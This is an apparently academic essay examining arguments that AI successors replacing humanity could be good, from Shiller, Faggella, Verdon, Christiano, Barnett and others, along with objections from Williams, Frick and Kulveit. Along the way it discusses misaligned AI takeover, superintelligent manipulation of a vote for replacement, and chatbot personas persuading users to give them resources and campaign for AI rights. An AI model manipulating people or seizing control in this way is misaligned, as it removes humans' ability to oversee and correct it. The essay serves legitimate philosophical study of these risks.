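Shiller calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle and defends it by comparing it with a principle that most people already accept. It would be wrong to heat the climate for our own economic gain. Yet the people who suffer most from the heat might never have existed if we had acted differently, so if their lives are still worth living, we have not made them worse off. Heating the climate must therefore be wrong because we chose a future with less well-being when we could have had one with more. Shiller sees no good way to accept that and still deny that we have a reason to choose a future with much more well-being.

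A second defence is that almost any large decision will harm some people in the distant future and benefit others. If we gave the harms much weight and the benefits almost none, we might have to reject many policies that do good overall.

Shiller also draws on Julian Savulescu's argument that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, this principle seems to favour the artificial child. Shiller considers the child's being made of silicon morally irrelevant.

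The extinction Shiller describes would be gradual, with humanity shrinking over generations and the last humans living in the company of their artificial descendants. Shiller rules out force against people now alive and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. People could still have natural children if they wished. Shiller takes no position on whether we have a duty to replace ourselves, and says only that it would be "the good and decent thing" to do.

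Shiller replies to three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection add something to life. Shiller agrees, but says we could give artificial beings the amount that suits them best, which is unlikely to be exactly the amount evolution gave us. The second is that we should improve humans instead. Shiller replies that starting afresh is probably easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the diversity of the world. Shiller replies that artificial beings might add more, and that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. That outcome, like the reserve of ten thousand people in the previous section, would not be a catastrophe by Ruth's standard. Someone who shares Ruth's worries might want to add a minimum population to her definition.

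Shiller accepts that some readers will take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He calls it "very reasonable" to hold that we could never know whether we had created artificial minds. I think this is the most serious difficulty, because extinction cannot be undone. Suppose a human future is worth 100, a future of flourishing artificial beings is worth 200, and a future of artificial beings who feel nothing is worth zero. Replacement then has the higher expected value only if we are more than 50% confident that the beings would be conscious and flourish. If their flourishing were worth 1,000 instead, the threshold would fall to 10%.

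The argument can favour replacement on weak evidence if the promised benefits are large enough, and they could be enormous. Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, discusses a "superpleasure machine" capable of far more happiness than any human. But we could also wait before replacing ourselves. If we can learn more about artificial consciousness in the meantime, a delay of fifty years may be a small loss compared with replacing everyone with machines that feel nothing.

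The argument also assumes that replacement would do comparatively little harm to existing people. The gradual process Shiller describes would spare them violence and loneliness, but some people would consider the end of their families or traditions a great loss in itself. Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of our own sex or race, a comparison that defenders of partiality towards humans reject.

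An essay from the research organisation Forethought makes a related case for handing control to AIs that pursue what is good. It argues that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway and that the default future is likely to be far from the best possible, so the result of a handover only has to be better than that default. It also suggests a compromise in which current values govern our region of space while AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible. Unlike Shiller's proposal, the compromise would not require humanity to die out, and Ruth might accept it if the agreement were secure.

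### Successors as insurance

Someone who finds Shiller's proposal appalling might still want AI successors in case humanity dies out for another reason. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça argue that we should prepare such successors now, because we cannot be certain of preventing climate change or a pandemic from killing everyone. They argue that a world in which AIs preserve part of what was valuable about human life would be better than one in which nothing does.

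Lavazza and Vilaça regard human extinction as a tragedy. They do not accept any deaths in exchange for replacement by AI, because people would die from some other cause. Even the story about the llamas supports trying to create a worthy AI successor if human extinction is almost inevitable. Ruth could support this plan and still consider extinction a catastrophe, so she would not have to change her risk figure.

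Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), replies that the effort of creating AI successors might be better spent on preventing extinction. The policy also works badly when the threat is AI itself, because a hostile superintelligence might stop the successors from being switched on. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors could already be in place and might fight back. Erler points out that if we had friendly AIs strong enough to defeat a hostile one, we could expect them to save humans too.

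Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the AI that destroyed humanity might be an acceptable successor. Erler thinks this is unlikely in the usual scenarios, where a system that probably isn't conscious pursues a badly specified goal. One example is an AI that gives everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. Nobody designed it to have a worthwhile life, so it would be surprising if it had one. Forecasters would have to estimate how likely such cases are.

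The proposal becomes stranger if the successors have no experience. Lavazza and Vilaça would instruct an AI system to behave in typically human ways, rather than upload anyone's mind. They allow that the system might feel nothing and yet be psychologically continuous with us, because it would carry on our beliefs, desires and memories. Erler accepts that this is coherent. On some theories of identity, we might survive as such systems. On some theories of well-being, surviving this way could be good for us, since knowledge, virtue and the satisfaction of desires might have value without any feeling.

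Erler doubts that these goods are worth much on their own, and asks how many of us would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker. We might play the piano brilliantly or finish an ambitious novel without being aware of it, and no conscious being would ever hear the music or read the book. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that successors without feelings could at least bear witness to what humans valued, and might later help create something that does feel. Their second point seems stronger to me because it treats unfeeling machines as a means to lives that matter. Erler, too, concludes that the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

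### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who runs the market research firm Emerj, uses the phrase "worthy successor" in talks and a long series of interviews. According to the definition quoted by Sutner and Ajao, who host a podcast for the publisher TechTarget, such a successor must exceed all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value".

Faggella predicts that humanity will most likely fade out soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Faggella doesn't think people will have much control over this, but hopes for "a nice way of bowing out". A successor might then travel to other galaxies and spread life far beyond the reach of humans.

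Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a talk in which Faggella told an invited audience why replacement would be good. He said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity carries as a torch. If AI could carry the flame further, and have joys that we can't imagine, he argued, we should let it. His argument is close to Shiller's, but he said less about how the change would happen and more about its scale.

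The torch argument therefore requires a conscious successor. The definition is less clear, largely because it depends on what "subsequently" means. If moral value follows automatically from intelligence and the ability to survive, an unfeeling machine could qualify, even though it would not carry consciousness forward. If moral value is a separate requirement, it is the hardest one to check. Engineers can test whether a system solves problems or survives attacks, but those tests don't show whether it feels anything.

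Guests on Faggella's interview series seem to emphasise different qualities in a successor. The economist Robin Hanson's episode is titled "A Successor Must be Adaptive", and the philosopher Susan Schneider's is titled "Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not". An adaptive successor would last, but a civilisation can last without anyone in it ever being happy.

The cosmologist Martin Rees puts consciousness first. According to the summary of his episode of The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the true tragedy would be wasting the chance to create a much more diverse and powerful future, not losing our species.

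"More moral value" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a successor would have a better life than a human, or that its life would matter more even if it were no happier. Schwitzgebel asks whether some beings might deserve priority over humans, as humans do over frogs. Even if they do, that only shows whom to save first in an emergency. Most people would save a child before a frog without wanting frogs to disappear.

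Some of Faggella's audience accept human extinction more readily than the definition requires. A researcher at a major AI company told Vox that it would be all right if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AIs that learned from human text. This is a weak version of the argument from descent, since a library could also preserve human text after we were gone.

### Intelligence as the direction of the universe

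Some technologists reach a similar conclusion without asking much about how the successors would live. According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk in 2015 of "speciesism", an unfair preference for one's own species. Page thought we should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed.

The accusation is incomplete as an argument. Its premise is that belonging to the human species does not in itself make a being matter more. Accepting this removes one reason to prefer humans but gives no reason to prefer digital minds. Shiller adds a reason by stipulating that digital minds would have much better lives than ours. Without that stipulation, the argument shows at most that a digital mind with equal capacities deserves equal consideration, and people don't normally have to give up their homes, let alone their lives, to others who matter as much as they do.

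Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts under the name Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He describes it as a "meta-religion" that involves "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more and more intelligent systems. He has also written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". According to Vox, the argument is that the universe tends to produce greater intelligence and the best thing we can do is help it, so we should develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense.

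The doubtful premise is that we should help the universe go where it is already going. The universe is also running down, as Greaves notes, and nobody thinks we have a duty to speed that up. To show that greater intelligence is worth having, Verdon would need to say what is good about it. One answer is that intelligent beings can have richer experiences, but then the value lies in the experiences, and some highly intelligent systems might have none. Another is that intelligence is good in itself, whether or not anyone enjoys it. This view is possible, but it needs its own argument, and it implies that Erler's world of unconscious pianists and chess players would be a success.

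### What each view would test for

The table lists the condition a successor must meet to count as worthy under each view. Some of these conditions are implied by the arguments rather than stated as formal tests.

| View | A successor is worthy if it... | Are human deaths acceptable? | Main claim about replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec and Minsky | carries human thought forward in improved minds | Nobody needs to die | Likely and better |
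| Sutton | is a more intelligent, designed being | Change should be voluntary | Inevitable, and something to welcome |
| Shiller | is conscious and has a much better life than humans, with more efficient use of resources | No killing or suicide; humans die out gradually | Better, but perhaps not a duty |
| Lavazza and Vilaça | preserves part of what is valuable about human life | No; extinction is a tragedy with another cause | Better than nothing |
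| Faggella | exceeds humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value | Expects humans to fade out, preferably gently | Very likely, and better if the successor is worthy |
| Page | is a digital mind, with no further test in the speciesism charge | The charge does not settle this | At least permissible |
| Verdon | is more intelligent | Yes, on Vox's account | Better, and the way the universe is heading |

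These views differ on which AI successors would count as a good outcome, and calling them all "flourishing" would hide the difference. A civilisation of brilliant machines that felt nothing would pass Verdon's test but fail Shiller's. Machines that spent their days in simple, contented conversation might pass Daniel's test, but Faggella would reject them if they were no more capable than humans.

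The choice of test also affects the risk figure. In Ruth and Daniel's forecast, AIs replace humans 20% of the time. If the AIs are more intelligent than humans in all those cases, someone who uses Verdon's test would report no risk from replacement, while Daniel reports 10%.

Someone who agreed with Rees might even worry about the other 80%. Suppose that in half of those futures humans survive but never create a conscious successor, and so waste the chance Rees cares about. If that counts as a catastrophe, the figure rises to 50%, and most of it comes from futures in which humans survive.

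## Why others would count replacement as a loss even if the AIs flourish

If Ruth and Daniel learned for certain that any AIs that replaced humanity would be conscious and happy, Daniel's risk figure would drop from 10% to zero, while Ruth's would stay at 20%. Ruth could have several reasons for still counting replacement as a loss, and they apply to different cases. Another person could therefore report the same 20% but disagree with her about whether a peaceful or voluntary replacement would be a loss.

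### Killing everyone and dying out

The simplest reason is that about eight billion people might die. By the existing-people standard, a violent takeover is a catastrophe whatever the AIs do next, and this judgment doesn't depend on a theory about the value of the human species. Even people who would welcome the end of humanity mostly agree. The philosopher David Benatar thinks coming into existence is always a harm and would like humanity to die out, but he accepts only "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and not "killing-extinction".

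Extinction may be bad for reasons beyond the deaths it involves. Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. The difference is that others will outlive them. A person therefore has to judge both how humanity ends and what is lost when there are no more humans.

Some philosophers think human extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. If a superintelligence used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last person died contentedly 120 years later, they would see nothing bad in it. Others think the absence of humans is a further loss, perhaps far greater than the deaths, so they would consider even this ending terrible. Benatar thinks the absence of humans would be an improvement.

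Whether the AIs are happy makes no difference to people who judge extinction only by how it happens. It matters a great deal to anyone who regrets extinction because it means fewer happy lives, since happy AI lives could replace the lost human ones. Someone who values humanity itself can't accept AIs as a substitute. Benatar would presumably object to the AIs too, because he thinks that even a pleasant life harms whoever lives it.

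Even a slow, voluntary end to humanity could be painful. The last generation could not comfort each other, as people do after most disasters, with the thought that life will go on. Benatar expects the final people to suffer so much that it might be right to create a few more people so that the population shrinks in stages. Shiller's proposal partly addresses this worry, because the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company.

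The strongest successionist reply to the deaths is that future digital lives could vastly outnumber them. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, estimate that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital lives. Eight billion deaths are less than one part in 10^48 of that number, so if every life counts equally, the gain far outweighs the loss.

This may show that the future as a whole would be better, which is what Daniel means by avoiding a catastrophe, but something catastrophic could still happen on the way. The Black Death was a catastrophe even though it raised the wages of many who survived it. The sum also doesn't show that it is permissible to kill for the sake of beings who don't yet exist. Many moral views forbid that, and both Shiller and Sutton reject the use of force. Most successionists would do better to concede the point and defend only a peaceful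 replacement.

### Taking humanity's side

Even if AIs replaced humans peacefully, the world would belong to someone else. Ruth may simply prefer humans, a preference that Larry Page called speciesist.

People who want to answer that charge often look for something special about humans, such as language or reason. The philosopher Bernard Williams instead argues in *The Human Prejudice* that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could matter more or less. Humans matter more to us, and we can say so without claiming that they matter more in some cosmic sense. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

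Critics reply that "she's human" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams thinks the two work differently, because racists who have to defend themselves make further, false claims about intelligence or character, while people who rescue a human being don't usually feel the need for a further claim. He admits that the preference for humans could still be a prejudice, one too deeply held for anyone to give reasons for it.

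His stronger argument is against the critics' alternative. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks the seriousness of killing depends on properties such as self-awareness and rationality. Critics who take this view have to explain why those properties matter. They could say that we value them, but we value human beings too. Or they could say that the universe is simply better for containing them, but that brings back the cosmic point of view.

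Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They find that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, which Williams thinks is an ethical idea we already have. We rarely put it into words because no other creature on Earth could make the same appeal for its own side.

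Next, suppose the aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Collaborators who have given up all partiality might hesitate, but they couldn't rule out that their hesitation was just another selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes Singer's reply: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever decide that humans had to be removed. But if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should accept it, just as we should reject "my country, right or wrong".

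This is the best reply to Williams, but it supports a weaker conclusion than successionists need. In Singer's example, humanity's survival would cause terrible harm. Shiller's argument requires only that humans be less happy than their replacements. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, would count missed happiness as well as misery and might agree with Shiller. A non-utilitarian can agree with Singer about his example and still refuse to make way for somebody happier.

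Savulescu, whose principle about choosing children Shiller borrows, makes a different objection. He considers species membership arbitrary, a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. If we found out that half of the people around us were made of silicon, we would probably not mind much. Grau replies that the everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics and would still include our silicon neighbours. That answers Savulescu, but successionists could use the same reply. If a shared life can make silicon people human in the sense that matters, some AIs might qualify one day, though AIs that took over by force would have a much weaker claim.

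Williams has another argument that seems less successful. Utilitarians sometimes picture an ideal observer who feels everyone's suffering equally, and recommend that we act as this observer would want. Williams thinks that anyone who took on so much suffering would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would feel all the happiness too. Grau defends Williams by comparing the case to Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child. But if suffering can outweigh any amount of joy, the argument counts against human life as much as against a civilisation of AIs.

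Partiality is easiest to understand in families. Few parents would let someone sterilise their children to make room for kinder and happier strangers. The chimps in the story about the llamas have the same reason to object, however good the llamas are.

A successionist can answer that a preference isn't right just because it is natural, since biology also gives us an urge to hurt our rivals, which we try to suppress. That is true, but we suppress that urge because it conflicts with most of what we care about, whereas love of family is a large part of what we care about.

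Partiality still has limits. A father may feed his own daughter first, but not by stealing another child's dinner. Similarly, people may refuse to give up their place to conscious AIs, but they may not mistreat those AIs or keep them off every empty planet. Williams notes that lies and violence often accompany group loyalty. An AI could also be loyal to its own kind, and it would have no reason to share Ruth's view of replacement.

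### Whether humanity is replaceable

Partiality explains why replacement would be a loss to us. Some philosophers go further and argue that humanity is worth keeping for its own sake, so even an outsider could regret its end. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. One is that, other things being equal, it is better if more happy lives are lived. The other is that humanity has "final value", or value in itself, and the right response to something with final value is to sustain it.

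Flourishing AIs could completely satisfy the first reason by living more lives than we would, and happier ones. They couldn't satisfy the second, because producing something else of value doesn't sustain what we had. The world would lose Icelandic if every Icelander switched to a more expressive language, even if the switch led to better poems.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler connects valuing something with wanting it to last. He argues that extinction shocks us partly because so much else would disappear with us, including singing, dancing, friendship, jokes and family celebrations. Other philosophers worry that we would leave projects unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, or that nobody would remember the dead.

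A successionist can reply that AIs might sing, joke, make friends, finish the science and remember the dead. This reply works for science and remembrance, because a theory of the universe is just as complete whoever completes it, and an AI historian could keep Shakespeare's memory alive. It doesn't work for activities that people value because they take part in them. AI celebrations wouldn't continue human ones, just as a neighbour's parties don't continue the celebrations of a family that has died out.

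A better reply is that we don't preserve every valuable thing regardless of what else is at stake. Cities pull down handsome old buildings to house people, and our own species exists only because earlier ones changed or disappeared. Humanity's final value gives us a reason to sustain it, but doesn't determine how strong that reason is. Ruth must also judge that losing humanity would be bad enough to count as a catastrophe. That is easy to believe, since almost everything people have ever cared about would disappear at once. But someone could accept Frick's argument and still decide that a very good AI future made up for the loss.

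It is also unclear what would have to survive for humanity to survive. The paper *‘Humanity’* observes that few people, when pressed, think humanity is simply all the humans now alive. People seem to treat it more like an organisation that exists independently of its members. A university remains the same university after every student and professor has changed, so perhaps AIs could join humanity and eventually carry it on alone. But if AIs destroyed humanity and flourished in its place, that would be more like knocking the university down and building a better one on the site.

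### Who could agree to it

Perhaps nobody has the right to impose even a wonderful replacement. Jan Kulveit notes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that most people want their children to inherit the future. Since successionists would deny them this, he expects force and trickery to be the main ways of bringing about the replacement. He adds that people today have no right to choose extinction for all the humans who might ever live, or against the wishes of the ancestors who struggled to get us here.

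The appeal to ancestors and possible people is the weaker part of the case against replacement. Our ancestors wanted many things that we rightly ignore, and it is hard to see how anyone can wrong a person who never exists. If possible humans had a claim to exist, possible AIs might have one too. Living people have a much stronger claim not to be replaced, and even if 99% of them agreed to it, about 80 million would still be against it.

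Replacing humanity should need far wider agreement than an ordinary change, and perhaps the agreement of everyone it would remove, because no human could reverse it afterwards. Successionists can reply that nobody asked everyone's permission for the steam engine or the internet, and that carrying on as we are also imposes a future on people who might have chosen another. They are right that we can't require unanimity for every major change, but later generations could regulate, improve or give up steam engines.

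The agreement would also have to be genuine. Kulveit points out that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an older chatbot, already persuaded people to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights, though the personas had not necessarily made much progress in moral philosophy. A superintelligence might win a unanimous vote through excellent arguments or manipulation, and the voters might not be able to tell which. A vote for replacement would be weak evidence of genuine agreement if the AIs that stood to benefit had run the campaign for it.

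The consent argument is about whether anyone may bring about the replacement, which is a separate question from how good the result would be. Daniel could accept the argument and still report a risk of zero, because he judges only the future that follows. Anyone who counts a lack of consent as part of the catastrophe also has to forecast whether humans would agree to be replaced.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

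Kulveit also argues for caution, because we understand consciousness, meaning and value so poorly that replacing humanity might destroy something important, perhaps permanently, before we understand it. Granting that the AIs would be conscious and happy removes some of this worry, but happiness may not be all that matters. A happy civilisation might still lack real friendship, or something else whose importance we haven't noticed yet.

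Shiller's argument looks weaker if we can wait and learn before deciding. Suppose again that a human future is worth 100, a good AI future is worth 200, and an AI future that lacks what matters is worth nothing. If we are 60% confident that the AI future would be good, replacing ourselves now has an expected value of 0.6 × 200 = 120, compared with 100 for staying. But if a century of research would settle the question, we could wait and then make way for the AIs only if their future would be good. Waiting would have an expected value of 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 100 = 160.

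The strongest reply is that waiting is dangerous. A commenter on Kulveit's essay argues that if there are many effective ways to destroy civilisation, people will find one before long, with or without powerful AI. The commenter therefore wants powerful AI as insurance, much as Lavazza and Vilaça do.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on the numbers. In the example, waiting is better as long as the chance of dying out in the meantime is below 25%, because 75% of 160 is 120. If a good AI future were worth 1,000, waiting would be worth 640 and replacement now 600, so a risk of just over 6% would make replacement the better choice. And if research could never settle the question, waiting would gain us nothing. Someone who expects humans to destroy themselves soon therefore has a serious case for creating AIs that could outlast us, but a much weaker one for having them replace us while we are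 still alive, since they could provide the same insurance by existing alongside us.

Kulveit would use the time to make people wiser, individually and together. A handover that humanity at its best chose after long reflection would be very different from one that competition forced on us. Another commenter finds this unrealistic, because human biology changes far more slowly than AI does and the world is still full of conflict decades after the United Nations was founded. That is a fair point about what will happen, but it gives no reason to think a rushed replacement would be good.

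Kulveit also warns that people sometimes defend the claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, which is easy to do, and then argue as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen soon, if nobody prevents them, would be good.

### Does relief explain the view?

These arguments come from a short appendix. Kulveit mainly discusses why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. He treats ideas as things that people copy, alter and pass on, so the ones that benefit the people who hold them tend to last.

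Kulveit's explanation begins with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Many people keep building AI even though they know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and they also want to think of themselves as good. He lists other sources of tension too, including sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side, and the habit of expecting technology to make life better.

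Successionism relieves several of these tensions at once. It lets people see the builders of AI as heroes, the end of humanity as a happy ending, and defeat as destiny. It combines ideas that are already in circulation: disgust at human cruelty, the idea of machines as our children, the campaign against prejudice, and talk of an inevitable arc of history. Kulveit adds that AIs may help to spread such ideas, since chatbot personas that claim to be conscious can win attention and protection from their users.

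This story is plausible, but the essay supports it mainly with quotations, not measurements. It does make a testable prediction that the tension should be greatest among people close to AI development and should grow as human-level AI approaches. But even if successionism were most popular among those people, that wouldn't prove the story right, since they might instead hold the view because they know more about AI. One commenter doubts that most successionists ever felt the fear or sadness that the view is supposed to relieve.

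The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection in the comments. He considers it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and thinks Kulveit could have written a similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. Another reader wondered whether a very high p(doom) might itself be comforting, because more bad news hardly hurts and nobody can blame you for not preventing something inevitable.

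A belief can also be both comforting and true. A patient who hopes for a clear test result may get one because she is healthy. Explaining why successionism appeals to people doesn't refute any of Shiller's premises, which readers can examine without knowing how anyone came to believe them.

Kulveit replies that questions about the nature and content of value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. He says that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and he suspects that careful reasoning explains little of successionism's spread. If he is right, the view's popularity among AI developers is poor evidence that it is correct. But evolution and upbringing also shaped the preference for our own species, so its defenders can't dismiss successionism because of its origins without applying the same test to their own view.

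### If people agree, survive or change

Each objection is strongest against a violent takeover. The table shows how far each one still applies in three gentler cases, again assuming that the AIs are conscious and happy.

| Objection | Everyone freely agrees to die out | Humans live on alongside the AIs | Humans gradually become the successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die because of AI | Fails, unless the last generation suffers | Fails | Fails |
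| We may prefer our own kind | Weaker, because people have given up their own claim | Fails, unless AIs take what humans need or rule over them | Fails if each generation sees the next as its own |
| Humanity is worth keeping | Applies | Fails, if human life keeps what made it valuable | Depends on what has to continue |
| Nobody may impose it | Fails, if everyone understood the choice | Applies if AIs take control without agreement | Fails if people are free to refuse |
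| The step is irreversible | Applies | Applies only to permanent loss of control | Weaker, because people can stop along the way |

If everyone freely agreed to let humanity end, that would remove the objection about consent but not Frick's, because something valuable would still be lost. In the same way, the disappearance of a language would be a loss even if its last speakers all chose not to teach it to their children. Someone who thinks that only the manner of the ending matters would see no loss in either case.

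If humans survive alongside the AIs, nearly every objection in this section disappears, except those about control. A world in which people live well while happy AIs settle distant galaxies isn't a replacement, and Ruth has no reason to fear it. But if the AIs also decide everything on Earth permanently, people have lost control, which many of them value, even if nobody has died. Williams's managerial aliens, who are kind and keep order but don't ask before changing us, illustrate this case.

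Gradual change is the hardest case to judge. Parents might improve their children a little in each generation, until their distant descendants were no longer biological. That would be more like apes becoming human than like the llamas replacing the chimps. But parents love their children for their own sake, and would be horrified to hear that they mattered only as a step towards something better. A process that rushed through the intermediate generations, or treated them as raw material, would lose part of what makes gradual change acceptable.

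It would also have to let people opt out. Suppose that almost everyone came to see having an ordinary human child as cruel, because enhanced children suffered so much less. A law against having ordinary children might then pass easily, and the last unenhanced families would disappear without violence but also without their consent. Ruth's standard counts this as a catastrophe once no humans remain, but it would also count it as one if every family had chosen the change gladly. If she exempted cases in which every family did, and thought they made up a quarter of the cases in which AIs replace humans, her estimate would fall from 20% to 15%.

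## Estimating how good a future run by misaligned AI would be

Daniel's 10% depends on the assumption that if AIs replace humans, there is a 50% chance that they will live rich, conscious lives. He has not yet defended this assumption, and Shiller's and Faggella's arguments don't support it, because they describe successors that people design or choose for their good qualities. If AIs take over because alignment has failed, they will be systems that companies built to write software or run factories, not ones chosen for those qualities. Someone who would welcome a worthy successor therefore still has to estimate how likely failed alignment is to produce one.

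### Christiano's good successors

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two reasons people might be glad if AIs built by humans spread through the universe and achieved their goals. The AIs might want what people want, or people might be glad even though the AIs want something else, as one can be glad when a stranger's plans work out. Christiano uses "alignment" to mean only that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants, which is a separate question from whether a future run by the AI would be good.

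Christiano also distinguishes whether an AI's welfare matters from whether we should be happy to see its goals achieved. A lonely, frightened AI that wanted to cover the Earth in solar panels would deserve kindness, but not control of the Earth. In the long run, an AI's goals matter more than its welfare because they shape everything it goes on to build. Christiano worries that people who rightly argue for treating AIs well will come to welcome whatever AIs choose to do. Companies will be able to train AIs to seem sympathetic, which makes this more likely.

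People who expect to like our AI descendants often picture them as children with strange tastes in art. Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading across the stars to maximise profit, or whatever has replaced it, though he considers neither comparison close to the truth. But for a firm, training an AI to do useful work is at least as much like founding a company as raising a child, so people who favour the comparison to children need to argue for it.

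Christiano also rejects the opposite view, that no misaligned AI could be a good successor. His counterexample is a deliberately far-fetched way to build an AI:

1. Simulate the Earth, and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent civilisation.
2. Just before that civilisation reaches our own stage of development, show its members the real world and give them control of it.
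3. Imagine that every civilisation in the universe does the same. Each gives up its home and receives another inside someone else's simulation, which seems better than everyone accepting a 10% chance of extinction.
4. To stop selfish civilisations from keeping their own planet and gaining a second one, hand over control only to simulated people who would have done the same for others.

Christiano calls the plan insane and hopelessly impractical. He offers it to show that at least one kind of misaligned AI would be a good successor. If one kind would be, many others probably would be too, and it becomes important to know which ones.

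Readers raised several objections when he published it. To predict whether simulated aliens would be generous, we would have to understand their societies, which might be as hard as aligning an AI. The aliens might also suspect a test and behave well until it was over. A more damaging objection for Daniel is that the aliens seem acceptable as successors because evolution would have given them something like our own values. They would have raised young, made friends and felt pain. The AIs in Daniel's forecast come from a training process, so the example gives him little reason to expect them to have similar values.

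Christiano counts an AI as a good successor only if he would rather give it the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned future scores 100 and extinction scores 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must score more than 90. He guessed that the flourishing of misaligned AI in general might recover only about 25% of the value we would lose by failing at alignment, though he thought further thought could move this to zero or above 90%. Even if he had an AI that was probably a good successor, he would rather build an aligned one, which would let people keep thinking before doing anything irreversible.

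By 2018, very few people had worked on which AIs would make good successors, even compared with the small number working on alignment. Christiano called the question neglected and urgent, and his best guess was that it was the most important question in moral philosophy. An answer would be useful only before powerful AI arrives, whereas most moral questions can wait until it has arrived safely.

### Barnett's case that misaligned AIs may do no worse

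The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that humans may have no advantage over misaligned AIs by the standard of total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the total well-being in them. Aligning AIs gives them human preferences, but total utilitarians would consider this an improvement only if it led to more well-being. Barnett considers two ways it might.

One argument that a future run by misaligned AIs would be worse is that aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious. Barnett sees little reason to think so, since developers would train both kinds on much the same human text. He also expects consciousness to be common among sophisticated minds. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet our last common ancestor with them was a very primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Most theories explain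 consciousness by how a system processes information, which a machine could do too. An AI's life could also go well without noble goals. Barnett finds a person's desire for a luxury watch no more worthy than an AI's desire for a paperclip, and getting either could feel good.

The other possibility is that humans are more likely to want a universe full of happy beings. Barnett replies that few humans are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people who deliberately create conscious beings mostly do it for purposes other than the beings' happiness, such as food. Many would also rather keep a wilderness wild than fill it with computers running happy minds. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. The AIs working for them would then be conscious only if conscious workers were cheaper to run, and the same would be true in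 a world run by misaligned AIs. Misaligned AIs would also have learned human concepts of happiness and fairness, and some might care about experience because they had it themselves.

Barnett concludes that, under total utilitarianism, the value of alignment is unclear and could plausibly be about zero. He thinks alignment is clearly valuable for people alive today, and he also bases his view on delaying AI largely on their interests.

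Barnett's argument is strongest against the assumption that a misaligned AI would have random goals. It is weaker as a reason to expect good goals, because understanding a value is different from holding it. A con artist understands trust, and Barnett accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without sharing human preferences. The octopus is also limited evidence, because it shows that consciousness can arise repeatedly in animals with nerves and vulnerable bodies, which AIs lack. One of Barnett's readers added that many people who expect disaster think of intelligence as skill at reaching goals, and of joy and friendship as things that humans happen to aim for. If they are right, a machine could be just as skilled without feeling any joy.

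### How likely the AIs are to feel anything

Experts tend to doubt that today's AIs are conscious but are much less sure about later ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that one would exist by 2034, and 70% by 2100. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 experts, found a median estimate of a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 65% chance that someone will create them by 2100. Neither survey provides quite the number Daniel needs, because a laboratory might build one conscious machine in a world run by unconscious ones.

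Shiller's argument for replacing humanity assumed that we could make conscious AIs. Nine years later, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, tried to measure the evidence on whether AIs are conscious. They used 13 perspectives on consciousness, including scientific theories and looser ideas, such as that a system is conscious if it seems like a person. They asked experts how likely a system was to have each of 206 properties, from representing itself to solving visual puzzles. Different properties count as evidence under each perspective, and the model weights each perspective's result by how plausible other experts find that perspective.

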